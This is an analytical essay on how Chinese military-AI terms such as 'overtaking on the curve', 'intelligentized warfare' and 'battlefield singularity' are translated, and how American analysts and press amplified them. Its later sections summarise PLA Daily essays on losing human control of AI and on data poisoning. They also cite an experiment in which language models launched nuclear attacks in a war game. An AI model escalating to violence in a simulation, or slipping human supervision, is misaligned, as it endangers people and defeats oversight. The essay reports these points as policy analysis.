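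The translation is clumsy but not misleading, and the weakness is in the source. Doshi called the commentary "authoritative and apparently pseudonymous". A pseudonymous commentary can be authoritative, because the Party press does use pseudonyms to publish the views of an institution. But a commentary by an unidentified writer on a newspaper's website ranks far below a plenum decision or a State Council plan, and Doshi acknowledged that Party officials are "generally guarded" about describing China's ambitions in these terms.

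Doshi's use of "leapfrog development" is more doubtful. He quoted Xi Jinping as saying in 2018 that new technologies offered an "important opportunity to promote leapfrog development", and added his own explanation that this would allow China to "bypass legacy systems and overtake competitors". Xi was speaking to the BRICS Business Forum in Johannesburg, and his sentence was about leapfrog development by "emerging market countries and developing countries" (新兴市场国家和发展中国家). Xi no doubt counted China among them and was thinking of its interests. Still, he was inviting Brazil, India and South Africa to skip stages of development, and a senator who heard the testimony would have thought he was announcing that China would pass the United States. "Leapfrog development" is a good translation, but the testimony left out the context.

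*China isn't playing tech catch up*, a 2018 South China Morning Post column by Holland, took a similar step. Holland began with the editor of China's *Science and Technology Daily*, who had described a "large gap" in science and technology between China and the developed West. Holland concluded that Beijing knew it was too far behind in existing technologies and was preparing "to dominate" in new ones such as AI. The first half of this conclusion is close to what *wandao chaoche* means, but "dominate" is a foreigner's addition, as it was when Eric Schmidt summarized the 2017 plan.

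By 2025 Doshi had centered his argument on a more explicit Chinese phrase. In *Examining Policies to Counter China*, Doshi (2025) told a House committee that China had a grand strategy to displace the American-led order, and that one part of it was to "catch up and surpass" (赶超, *ganchao*) the United States technologically. *Gan* means "to catch up", and *chao*, "to pass", is the same word as in *chaoche*.

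### A wish to pass, and a fear of falling behind

Doshi's stronger phrase is a good reply to anyone who would explain the idiom away, because *chaoche* means to overtake. If General Liu had only wanted the PLA to keep up, he could have used an ordinary word for that. The wish is also old. In the late 1950s, under Mao, the slogan was 超英赶美, "surpass Britain and catch up with America". American analysts are right when they say that many Chinese officials and strategists would like to pass the United States in technology, and the idiom is fair evidence for it.

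The idiom *wandao chaoche* ("overtaking on the curve") does not show when China means to overtake, in which technologies, at what cost, or what it would do with the lead. Evidence for those things has to come from budgets, targets and procurement. The idiom also does not show whether China expects to succeed.

Bresnick has the most systematic evidence on that point. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defense industry wrote another 16. The writers generally thought that AI gave China a unique chance to catch up with or surpass the United States militarily. Many of them also worried that the PLA was behind, and some doubted that China could develop the technologies it needed. They complained of poor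 military data, inadequate high-end sensors and weak testing, and they worried that AI systems were not trustworthy enough to use in war.

Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so they can't show how pessimistic Chinese experts are on average. He also counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because writers may suffer for criticizing the PLA openly. That assumption is reasonable, though it will sometimes lead him to read routine advice as an admission of weakness. Even so, the articles show that hope of overtaking and fear of being left behind commonly go together, often in the same author.

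The fear was still evident in May 2026, when Zhang Zhan, the political commissar of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, published an article in *Study Times*, the paper whose website had carried the commentary Doshi quoted. *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhang described a "severe and complex" environment for innovation and called for breakthroughs that would "fundamentally reverse dependence on others". Unlike the writer Doshi quoted, Zhang is a senior official who signed his article.

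### Chinese arguments against trying to overtake

Some Chinese scholars, including Huang Ping, who teaches public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, think overtaking is the wrong aim. In an essay of September 2025, which the newsletter Sinification published in English as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang criticizes the hope of a shortcut that the idiom encourages, though he doesn't discuss curves. He thinks China is weak at original breakthroughs ("from 0 to 1") and strong at improving and selling what already exists ("from 1 to 10"). He accuses some Chinese experts of "blind" confidence after recent successes. His team's interviews with research institutions and companies in two of China's richest regions were much less encouraging.

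Huang therefore advises against "blindly pursuing" either total catch-up or 反超 (*fanchao*, coming from behind to take the lead). He writes that the United States wants to win, but that for China "not losing" (不输) would amount to a win. He would put less money into basic research and have hospitals, schools, transport systems and state-owned companies buy AI products, which would give Chinese firms customers and the experience to improve. China would still have to keep up with each new generation of technology, so his plan is roughly to stay in the leading group.

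Di Dongsheng of Renmin University also prefers spreading AI through the economy to chasing a breakthrough, but he is far more combative. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman. He wants China to offer cheap, open models to developing countries with a "land-grabbing" mentality, at a loss if necessary, and likens this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. He also says Chinese technology companies are overtaking their American rivals across the board (全面赶超). Huang's essay may reassure American readers, but Di's shows that the same preference for practical applications can serve conquest of the market as well as restraint.

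Both men are academics, and neither essay is government policy, although Di has frequent exchanges with officials in several ministries. But their preference for applications matches the "AI+" policy that the State Council had issued the month before.

American critics of China can fit this preference into their argument too. De La Bruyère told a Senate committee in July 2025 that Beijing was winning the technological competition "because it isn't racing" and was "playing a completely different game" (*Innovation in the Crosshairs*, 2025). This is very close to the idea of *huandao chaoche*, changing lanes to overtake. It is also hard to reconcile with the usual race narrative, because a country that isn't racing gives the United States no reason to race. De La Bruyère accordingly told the senators that America could not recover "by racing at all".

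## "Intelligentized" warfare: smart, intelligent or a new kind of war

The 2017 headline about General Liu Guozhi and overtaking on the bend began with another disputed term, 军事智能化 (*junshi zhinenghua*), which Kania translated as "military intelligentisation". *Junshi* means "military", but *zhinenghua* is harder to translate. It is the source of "intelligentized warfare", which many English-language studies of the PLA now use as the name of China's theory of future war.

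| 智 | 能 | 化 |
|---|---|---|
| *zhi* | *neng* | *hua* |
| intellect, wisdom | ability | turn into; "-ize", "-ization" |

The first two characters together mean "intelligence" and form the second half of 人工智能, the Chinese term for AI. *Hua* works much like "-ize" in English, but Chinese writers attach it to far more words.

Most Chinese people meet *zhineng* in shops, as the "smart" in 智能手机 (smartphone) and 智能家居 (smart home). Adding *hua* gives 智能化, which describes the process of making something smart, or the result, such as a factory with new sensors and robots. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for the 智能化 of companies and of 社会治理 ("social governance"), by which it meant using AI in the courts, city management and environmental protection. Kania mentioned in a footnote to *Battlefield Singularity* that the same term can describe an autonomous drone or a "smart" device.

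*Hua* is just as ordinary in military Chinese. The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a defense white paper with an official translation, lists four trends in weapons, all ending in *hua*: 远程精确化、智能化、隐身化、无人化. The official English is "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy or unmanned", with no "-ized" in any of the four. Near the start, the translation also renders 社会信息化 as "the information society", but it uses "informationized" for 信息化 when the term describes war.

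### Mechanized, informatized, intelligent

PLA writers do use the word in a particular way, as the third term in a series. The first two are 机械化 (*jixiehua*, "mechanization") and 信息化 (*xinxihua*, "informatization" or "informationization"). *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, explains how the three differ. Mechanized forces replaced muscle with machines, so the range and destructive power of a tank or ship mattered most. From the 1990s, informatized forces connected their tanks, ships and aircraft in networks, and tried to collect information while denying it to the enemy. In the third stage, AI takes over some of the work that people do in an informatized force.

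"Informatization" had official standing long before "intelligentization". *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2019 commentary by Masaaki Yatsuzuka published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), traces the history. After watching the United States win the Gulf War, the PLA prepared for "local wars under high-tech conditions". Under Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002, this became local wars "under conditions of informatization". In 2015 the government confirmed a further change, to "informationized local wars", in the military strategic guideline. *China's New Military Strategy* (Fravel, 2015) explains that this guideline is China's national military strategy, which the Central Military Commission uses to direct all of the PLA's combat-related activities.

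Chinese military writers disagree about whether *zhinenghua* war is a new kind of war. Iida (2022) sorts their arguments in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, another study from the Japanese institute. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University think it is. They argue that every major advance in technology, such as gunpowder or the steam engine, has changed weapons first, then military organization and tactics, and finally the form of war, and that AI will do the same. Li Minghai, at the same university, reaches a similar conclusion from economics, arguing that farming societies fought with spears and swords and industrial ones with tanks and aircraft, so a society in which AI does much of the thinking will have its own kind of war.

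Others see intelligentized warfare as a continuation of informatized warfare. Wang Li, who works for a state-owned defense electronics company, treats the adoption of AI as "the inheritance and development" of informatization and expects it to change warfare gradually. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's infantry college wrote in the *PLA Daily* that *zhinenghua* war was once a subcategory of informatized war, alongside "digital" and "networked" war, and call it the highest form of informatized war. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position. He argues that AI is a kind of information technology, so a war fought with it is still informatized war, but that AI could become as revolutionary as nuclear weapons if it develops far enough.

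Major General Wang Kebin, who had run informatization for the PLA's General Staff, also placed *zhinenghua* inside informatization. According to Kania, he described an "information revolution" in three stages: digitalization, networking and then *zhinenghua*. The better-known series that begins with mechanization also ends in *zhinenghua*, so a translator can't tell from the word alone whether an author means a new era of war or the latest stage of informatization.

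The PLA also did not finish one stage before starting the next. In the 2019 white paper, the government admitted that the PLA had "yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needed better informatization. By November 2020, the defense ministry was saying that the PLA had "basically achieved" mechanization. Kania pointed out in China Brief's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* (2019) that the PLA had to pursue all three processes at once, which made modernization harder but might let it skip some steps.

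### "Smart" and "intelligent" in official English

China's official translators have not settled on one rendering.

| Year | Document | Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Defense white paper | 智能化 (of weapons) | "smart" |
| 2017 | Party Congress report | 军事智能化 | "intelligent military" |
| 2019 | Defense white paper | 智能化战争 | "intelligent warfare" |
| 2022 | Party Congress report | 智能化 (after "mechanization" and "informatization") | "the application of smart technologies" |

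"Smart" was an unfortunate word to use for weapons because Americans have called guided munitions "smart bombs" since the Vietnam War. In the Chinese government's 2015 white paper, "smart" came straight after "precise", so a reader could easily have thought the two words meant the same thing. "Intelligent" is better because it at least suggests AI.

The 2019 white paper contains the sentence that foreign analysts quote most often: 战争形态加速向信息化战争演变，智能化战争初现端倪. In the official translation, war is "evolving in form towards informationized warfare" and "intelligent warfare is on the ...". Kania quoted the sentence twice that summer, in China Brief and in The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019), both times with "intelligentized warfare". Iida also uses "intelligentized", in italics for emphasis, though the rest of his wording nearly matches the official English.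 Yatsuzuka's NIDS commentary kept "intelligent". Kania and Iida were entitled to translate the Chinese themselves, but an English reader who sees "intelligentized" in quotation marks will naturally assume that the Chinese government chose the word.

None of these versions corrects a more important problem at the end of the sentence. 初现端倪 (*chu xian duanni*) means that the first signs have appeared, while "on the horizon" means that something has not arrived yet. The NIDS commentary is more exact in its Japanese original, where the beginnings of such a war "can be seen". The official translators also left out 加速 (*jiasu*, "accelerating"), which Kania restored. Both changes make the shift look slower in English than in Chinese, though there is no way to tell whether the translators intended this.

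The sentence comes from a passage on growing military competition around the world. Just before it, the government describes the United States as seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology, and just after it, the government warns of a widening technological gap and admits that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". In context, the sentence describes where war is going, and it was written by a government that thinks others are ahead. Xi Jinping gave the PLA the clearest order to speed up 军事智能化 in his report to the 2017 Party Congress. Chinese writers also often cited foreign examples. NIDS mentions a *PLA Daily* commentary from December 2017 that warned about American and Russian plans for military robots published in 2013 and 2014.

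### Why Kania chose "intelligentization"

Kania explained in 2017 that she preferred "intelligentization" to "smart" because an article in *China Military Science*, a journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, had already used the word in English, and because it showed the parallel with "informatization". The word is therefore not a Western invention. She has since listed the alternatives as "intelligent", "intelligencization", "smartification" and "AI-ification", mentioned "cognification" as an English word for something similar, and invited other suggestions.

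The coinage "intelligentization" helps readers see when Chinese texts use the same term. Readers have no reason to connect "smart technologies" in a speech with "intelligent warfare" in a white paper. People following policy need to see the connection, because officials repeat set phrases deliberately. English also lacks a good plain noun for the process. Pollpeter and Kerrigan prefer "intelligent warfare" for the use of AI in combat, but they still need "military intelligentization" for the broader adoption of AI throughout the armed forces.

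The obvious alternative to that noun is "military intelligence", which already means something else. CNA's notes give the title of a *PLA Daily* article on adopting AI as "Let Military Intelligence Enter the Track of Scientific Development", which an American reader would expect to be about spies. The English version of the NIDS commentary has a similar problem. It describes people who hope to see coast guards and militias use drones and AI as wanting to promote "intelligence" in their operation.

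Even specialists can confuse these terms. Iida follows "informatized warfare" with the characters for *zhinenghua* war in the first sentence of his introduction. This is plainly a slip, and he gives the right characters later in the same paragraph, but a reader who relied on the first sentence would date China's interest in AI warfare to the early 2010s. According to NIDS, the phrase "intelligent warfare" began to appear in Chinese papers and newspapers only around 2017.

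The coinage can also mislead readers. Chinese speakers use *zhinenghua* to describe rice cookers as well as warfare, but "intelligentized" appears almost only in English writing about China's armed forces. The translation therefore makes an ordinary word look like the name of a secret doctrine, and readers will expect a term this strange to have a precise definition.

*Zhinenghua* has no agreed definition. Kania has written that the term is hard to define and that PLA authors use it in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways. Li Shijiang and colleagues define *zhinenghua* war by its reliance on AI, while Li Minghai's definition starts from the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices). English translations also vary, even between two studies from the same Japanese institute. Li Minghai's phrase for the weapons is "intelligentized weaponry" in Iida's study and "intelligent weaponry"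 in Yatsuzuka's commentary.

"AI-enabled warfare" would be a better translation in most places, with the Chinese term given once for specialists. American officers already describe their own plans this way, so readers could compare the two countries without assuming from the start that the PLA is doing something exotic. The phrase would fit Li Minghai's definition less well and would lose the parallel with mechanization and informatization, though a translator could explain that parallel in a sentence.

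### CNA's survey of 52 articles

Pollpeter and Kerrigan wanted to know what Chinese writers meant by the term after Xi's 2017 order. They searched for both "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" in articles published between October 18, 2017, the day of Xi's speech, and December 1, 2020. They found 52 articles from six outlets and coded the articles by theme. The *PLA Daily* supplied 69 percent of them, and writers from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top institute for military research, wrote more than a quarter.

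Most of the writers didn't define intelligent warfare, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no consensus on what it meant. They did find three common themes: the new warfare would depend on AI and autonomous machines, combine human and machine intelligence, and use AI in everything from command to logistics. Thirty-one of the articles covered data, algorithms or computing power, and 34 covered humans and machines working together. Most of the writers expected people to stay in command, especially of strategy, though a minority thought machines would eventually replace them.

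The writers also saw dangers. Some argued that AI would favor whoever struck first, or that cheap robots would make war more likely by reducing its deaths and expense. They pointed out that enemies could corrupt an AI system's data and that current systems performed badly in unfamiliar situations. They also raised the ethical concerns that machines might not distinguish civilians from soldiers, that operators might become numb to killing, and that it would be hard to decide who was responsible when something went wrong.

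Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had "yet to reach an official understanding" of the basic features of intelligent warfare, and that it would probably need one before it could write doctrine. They also expected the PLA to keep adopting AI while the debate continued. Both conclusions seem right. A vague term need not mean weak intentions, since armies often buy equipment before they agree on how to use it.

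The survey has limits, some of which Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge. The articles came from newspapers rather than research journals, and they reveal little about the systems the PLA was building. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also chose articles because they contained the term *zhinenghua*, which would exclude a PLA engineer who wrote about target recognition without using it. The survey therefore can't show how important the concept is in Chinese military thinking as a whole. It is much better evidence of disagreement, because the writers who used the term were the most likely to share a doctrine if one existed.

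Zhang Long (2024) took a similar view in a later article for the Chinese navy's newspaper, *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*. He told naval personnel that AI could "disrupt the form of war" but not change its essence, which was still political. He warned them against both contempt for AI and the belief that it could do anything. The US Naval War College translated the article and, like CNA, chose "intelligent warfare". The translators also wrote "smart technology" in the same passage without losing clarity.

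### The term in American assessments

In its 2021 and 2022 annual reports to Congress on China's military power, the Pentagon presented "intelligentized warfare" as the PLA's own name for its vision of future conflict, in which armed forces would use AI at every level. It also listed "intelligentization", with mechanization and informatization, among the PLA's goals for 2027. This is a fair account of Chinese policy, because the Party's Central Committee had called for the integrated development of all three in October 2020. But the coined word "intelligentized" is only one possible English translation of the PLA's term, and the Chinese government had used "intelligent warfare" in its own translation in 2019.

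*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) makes far stronger claims. Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, argues that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* marks a "decisive doctrinal turn", makes intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm of future conflict" and serves as a "blueprint for China's military future". He expects the PLA to use DeepSeek, a Chinese family of language models, for war games and propaganda. He also suggests that China may field immature systems earlier than democracies because it faces fewer legal and ethical limits.

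Much of this depends on treating a National Defense University textbook as doctrine, though the university's scholars were still arguing about the term when CNA collected its articles. The textbook shows that the university has adopted the term and can indicate what officers are learning, but only the Central Military Commission can commit the PLA to a way of fighting, through the strategic guideline and the regulations that follow from it. In 2019 Kania thought the guideline might be revised "someday" to focus on intelligentized wars. Yatsuzuka suspected that a new guideline had already taken them into account, but he could not confirm it because the PLA does not publish its guidelines. Mayer's link for the textbook also leads to CASI's machine translation.

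His argument about ethics needs separate evidence. The writers CNA studied worried about civilian deaths and responsibility, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought this might mean China was open to talks on military AI, which modestly supports the case for safety cooperation. But they added that China had officially supported only limited controls on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Newspaper articles also don't bind the PLA. Kania, writing before most of these articles appeared, thought the PLA had discussed the legal and ethical issues relatively little. The evidence is mixed, and translating *zhinenghua* differently wouldn't make it clearer.

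### What depends on the word

The main facts about Chinese policy remain if "intelligentized" is replaced with "AI-enabled". Xi ordered the PLA to adopt AI faster in the Party's most authoritative kind of document. The government believes AI is changing how wars are fought and fears being left behind. PLA writers want AI in weapons, command, training and logistics, and several of those in CNA's survey hoped it would help China catch up with or surpass the United States. An American planner would have good reason to prepare for this whether the word was translated as "smart", "intelligent" or "intelligentized".

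Claims that the PLA has a single, finished theory of AI war, by contrast, draw much of their plausibility from an English word that looks like the name of one. The same is true of part of a claim in *Battlefield Singularity*, where Kania lists an "expansive concept of 'intelligentization'" among the reasons the PLA's use of AI might prove distinctive. The concept is broad, as one would expect of a word that Chinese speakers also apply to kitchens and traffic lights. If an American general promised to make the whole force "smarter", few people would look for a distinctive strategic concept behind the word.

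Chinese officers disagree about whether AI will bring a new kind of war, and the term *zhinenghua* is compatible with either view. An analyst who thinks the PLA has decided on a radically new way of fighting would need evidence from what the PLA orders, buys and practices.

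## The "battlefield singularity": how a speculation became a doctrine

English readers associate "intelligentized" warfare with the "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. Kania introduced many American readers to the phrase in 2017 and made it the title of her CNAS report. The Chinese word is 奇点 (*qidian*), literally "strange point". Chinese physicists use it for the singularity inside a black hole, and writers on technology use it, as in English, for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. "Singularity" is the right translation. The dispute is about how much one can infer about the PLA from the article the phrase comes from.

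### Chen Hanghui and the decision loop

Kania's report has more than 300 endnotes, but the four that support what she wrote about the singularity and its consequences all cite the same article, Chen Hanghui's 人工智能：颠覆性改变"游戏规则" ("Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game"). Chen belonged to the Nanjing Army Command College, a school for army officers. China Military Online, a PLA news site, published the article on March 18, 2016, three days after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Researchers from the PLA's leading academies held a workshop on what the match meant for military command, and two writers in the *PLA Daily* later likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

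In Kania's summary, Chen argued that AI lets armies decide faster, and that they speed up their operations to seize the initiative. At some point the human mind can no longer keep pace. Commanders then supervise instead of taking part in each decision, but keep the final authority. Intelligent machines do most of the fighting, and people remain "planners, administrators, and commanders".

American military writers describe these arrangements with three prepositions, which Chinese writers have borrowed. A human is *in* the loop if a weapon waits for approval before each strike, *on* the loop if the weapon acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it, and *out of* the loop if it acts without supervision. In Chinese, 人在回路中 (*zhong*, "in") and 人在回路上 (*shang*, "on") differ only in the last character. As Kania described the article, Chen moved commanders from *in* the loop to *on* it, which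 would be a large change but would leave people in charge.

"Out of the loop" comes from Kania's own analysis. She wrote that "there is also recognition within the PLA" that future war could require taking humans out of the loop. She added cautions in a footnote to this sentence but cited no Chinese source. Her endnotes include other Chinese works on related subjects, but she didn't cite them for the singularity. Engineers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology discussed the difference between humans "in" and "on" the loop in a 2010 survey of drone control, and used it again in a 2016 patent for a system that would let one operator control several drones. Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya wrote in *China Military Science* about the challenges AI posed for command.

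### Kania's cautions

Kania was careful in the body of the report. She wrote that "certain PLA thinkers" expected a trend toward a singularity, and that the human mind "could" prove unable to keep up. She found no "coherent, consensus set of ideas" about AI in warfare within the PLA, and she called her analysis "somewhat speculative". She cited two doubters, Li Renbo and Huang Jin, whose September 2017 article called for "cool thinking" about AI. She thought the PLA unlikely to move toward full autonomy soon, partly because its officers saw advantages in combining human and machine intelligence.

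In her June 2017 article, Kania cautioned that the PLA's command habits might make it more willing to rely on AI, since a computer would let its leaders work around unreliable people. Senior Chinese commanders like to keep decisions at the top and tend to distrust their subordinates. Some use modern communications to bypass the ranks in between and direct small units themselves, a practice known as 越级指挥 ("skip-echelon command").

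In November Kania added the opposite argument, that leaders reluctant to delegate to a colonel may also be reluctant to delegate to a machine, especially when the weapons are strategic. The PLA keeps its missile force and its space and cyber forces under the direct control of the Central Military Commission. She also thought the Party might resist any use of AI that seemed to threaten its authority. That summer the Chinese company Tencent had shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party, which one of them called "corrupt and incompetent".

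The second argument seems at least as strong as the first. An army that exists to keep a party in power has good reason to want predictable machines, although in a war it might still let them make decisions if it expected to lose otherwise.

In 2021 Kania cited Chen's article again, in an academic journal. She wrote in a note that she did not consider it "an official or entirely authoritative perspective", though she saw similar sentiments recurring in a range of reasonably authoritative writing. In another note she mentioned more skeptical Chinese writers and thought some disagreement within the PLA was likely. This was a fair assessment, but she made it four years after using the article's most striking word in the title of her report.

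### From an endnote to a headline

The first hedges disappeared within Kania's own work. Chen was one author, but both her June article and her November report referred to him as "certain PLA thinkers". In the body of the report, these thinkers expected that AI "could result in a trend toward" a singularity. In the executive summary, they "even anticipate the approach of" one, at which human cognition "can no longer keep pace". The summary kept "certain" but dropped "could", which appeared twice in the longer passage.

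The title, *Battlefield Singularity: Artificial Intelligence, Military Revolution, and China's Future Military Power*, omits the attribution to "certain PLA thinkers" and the quotation marks that Kania put around "singularity" in the text. Most of the report is about drones, data, training and industry, but someone who sees only the cover will take "battlefield singularity" for a Chinese plan or concept that the report explains.

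The report's publisher, CNAS (2017), posted the summary on its website on November 28, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted it. Both versions kept the phrase "certain PLA thinkers" and the next sentence, in which Kania wrote that the PLA recognized the importance of people and machines working together and was probably concerned about controllability, but might be less averse than others to taking humans out of the loop.

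Two days later the technology site TNW published *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017). It quoted the sentence about "certain PLA thinkers" in full, but introduced it as Kania's observation on "the direction the PLA is pursuing". This presented a few people's speculation as the PLA's policy. TNW also stopped quoting just before the sentence about human-machine collaboration and controllability. TNW wrote that the American lead in AI would last another five years "before vanishing", whereas Kania concluded that China "may have the capability to overtake" the United States.

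Shephard Media, a defense trade publication, went much further. Its article *China's AI revolution threatens US* says the report has raised alarm over China as an AI superpower "that could effectively destroy the American military by 2030". Kania's summary and conclusions contain no such forecast. She described a military competitor equal to the United States that might gain an advantage, and her summary gives 2030 as the State Council's target date for China to become a center of AI innovation.

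Another news story, reposted by the business information association BIIA, kept the statement that only "some" PLA thinkers expected a singularity, but it exaggerated the American source by calling CNAS "a research arm of the US intelligence community". CNAS is a private think tank, and Kania worked from public documents. A reader who believed the description would have assumed that her account was based on secret evidence.

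The story about obsolete humans came from Michael Peck's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* in The National Interest. The headline continues "Humans Are Obsolete", but Peck's first sentence has "almost obsolete". His main source was a different Chinese article, which the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office had translated in part. That article predicted that human fighters would "fade away from the first line of fighting", which is a prediction about where people will fight. It also predicted that brain implants and external skeletons would turn soldiers into "superman combatants", which implies that humans would still have a role in war.

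Peck then quoted Kania as writing that "certain PLA thinkers" expect that AI "will result in a trend" toward the singularity, but she wrote "could result" in both her June article and her November report. Either Kania used the stronger verb in another piece that year or someone changed it in copying. Peck kept the word "certain", but he had already presented the whole subject as "China's terrifying vision of future warfare".

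### "PLA strategists believe"

Policy analysts were more careful than the press, but some also dropped the qualification about who held these views. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, states that "PLA strategists also believe" that autonomous systems "will gradually replace human frontline combatants". It omits "certain" or "some" before "PLA strategists" and replaces "could" with "will".

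This is probably accurate for soldiers at the front. Iida found that PLA writers also expected people to withdraw from the front to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command campaigns. He found that these writers expected commanders and AI to make decisions together, each covering the other's weaknesses.

The writers Iida studied generally expected machines to replace riflemen but not generals. A reader who already knows about the "battlefield singularity" can easily miss this distinction and take "PLA strategists believe that machines will replace humans at the front" as confirmation that the PLA also expects machines to take over command.

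None of these writers called the singularity a doctrine, but the phrases "the direction the PLA is pursuing" and "China's terrifying vision" give much the same impression. A better translation of 奇点 would not have prevented that.

### Faster wars, and warnings about control

The idea that war is becoming too fast for people does recur in the PLA's newspaper. In May 2021 the PLA Daily (2021) printed a Military Forum article giving the time armies had needed in recent wars to complete the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). The term comes from an American colonel, John Boyd.

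| War | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | almost none, for drones that both find and strike targets |

According to the article, decisions that rest only on a commander's experience now look "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). The figures make the trend seem smoother than it was, because the last entry describes a drone hitting a target it has just found, a much smaller task than deciding where to send an army. Still, the article's premise is essentially Chen's, and it appeared in a more prominent publication.

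A year earlier, on May 7, 2020, an article in the PLA Daily (2020) had warned about where such speed could lead. It ran on the same page under the same editor, and one of the risks it described in using AI for war was competition. It said AI systems were not yet robust or predictable, but countries would take risks with them anyway because no great power dared to fall behind its rivals. The article called this a "prisoner's dilemma" (囚徒困境), in which each side acts sensibly for itself and both end up worse off.

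Reliability was another concern. Having several armies' AI systems on one battlefield would complicate conditions, and interactions between the systems could cause more accidents and mistakes. Enemies would also routinely try to break into each other's systems, and algorithms trained on large amounts of data were still easy to mislead with poisoned data.

The article's discussion of autonomy comes closest to the idea of a battlefield singularity. The article warned that human supervision may weaken greatly or even disappear as AI spreads from tactics to strategy. In its hypothetical fully automated battlefield, AI systems pick out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, as soon as war begins and plan fast, precise strikes on them. The other side has less time to respond, so each side becomes more inclined to strike first, and strategic stability suffers. The article also warned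 that if machines make the strategic decisions too, a misjudgment could have "devastating" (毁灭性) results.

Chen, as Kania summarized him, treated the pressure of speed mainly as a reason to reorganize armies, while the *PLA Daily* article described it as a danger to China as well as to its enemies. The article offers some support for the safety-cooperation case, since a prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a problem an enforceable agreement could solve. It also supports part of the race narrative, because someone who thinks no great power dares to fall behind presumably doesn't expect China to hold back alone.

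### What an officer's essay can show

These articles are not official policy, but editors review what appears in military newspapers, so a published essay at least shows what an officer may say in public. In the footnote to her remark about taking humans out of the loop, Kania doubted that the PLA had reached a consensus, but thought it noteworthy that Chinese officers discussed the possibility openly. She had also heard from PLA academics that some instructors were starting to teach about AI's effect on future war.

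Some articles have a more official purpose. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024) explained the advantages of unmanned forces to readers of the Chinese navy's newspaper. According to the English translator's note, it belonged to a series that helped naval personnel understand Xi Jinping's call for faster development of such forces. Such an article can show how the navy explains an existing order, so it is better evidence of policy than an officer's forecast on a news site.

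American officers publish forecasts too. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes human operators as "falling off the loop" as AI overtakes them, and discusses what a singularity might do to war. Zweibelson directed the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, and the article appeared in an American military journal. A Chinese analyst who presented it as the Pentagon's plan for automated war would be seriously mistaken, even with a perfect translation. The analyst could reasonably conclude that some people in the American military were thinking about the subject and free to publish on it.

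### The *PLA Daily* on AGI

A more recent essay deserves more attention than Chen's. On January 21, 2025, the *PLA Daily* gave a full page of its Military Forum section to Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's AGI带来的战争思考 ("Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI"). Rong and Hu were both at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu had held the rank of major general and had led the design of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. Kania's 2017 report cites a 2016 lecture by Hu on an American program to help commanders make decisions.

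Rong and Hu wrote out 通用人工智能 once and then used the English letters "AGI". This removes most of the ambiguity that the Chinese term has in civilian plans, where it may only mean general-purpose AI. They clearly meant a machine on a par with humans. They thought it would change war more than mechanization or informatization had, and would give the attacker such an advantage that striking first might become the best defense.

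They also worried about control. They asked whether anyone could give AGI the authority to fire weapons, since withholding it would make AGI a much weaker deterrent and granting it would make human lives depend on machines. They cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They concluded that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values, and that the PLA should "boldly embrace" AGI while staying cautious. They ended with two immediate tasks, learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against a surprise attack by an enemy using it.

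An error in the essay suggests that it relies partly on news coverage. The essay credits Cornell University with an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in a war game. Researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions did the work, and Cornell only hosts the archive where they posted it.

The essay got little attention abroad until 2026. A blog published a partial translation with errors that January, and a full English version followed, made with help from AI and then edited and annotated by a human translator. The translator argued that, given Hu's position and the newspaper's editorial review, his writing about AGI there "is not futurism". They thought the essay showed that people within the PLA's institutions were treating AGI as a profoundly unusual technology, and said it would be wrong to assume that such thinking was absent from China's "uppermost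 echelons".

The first of these conclusions is reasonable. The second goes further than the evidence, because Hu was a respected professor who advised and taught commanders, and the essay doesn't show what the Central Military Commission thought of his questions. He also left many of them open, which would be odd in a statement of policy. The translator reported no visible follow-up to the essay. If it had set a new official line, other officers would probably have repeated its phrases, as they do with an approved *tifa*. Instead, PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to more practical matters, such as procurement and how to use DeepSeek's models.

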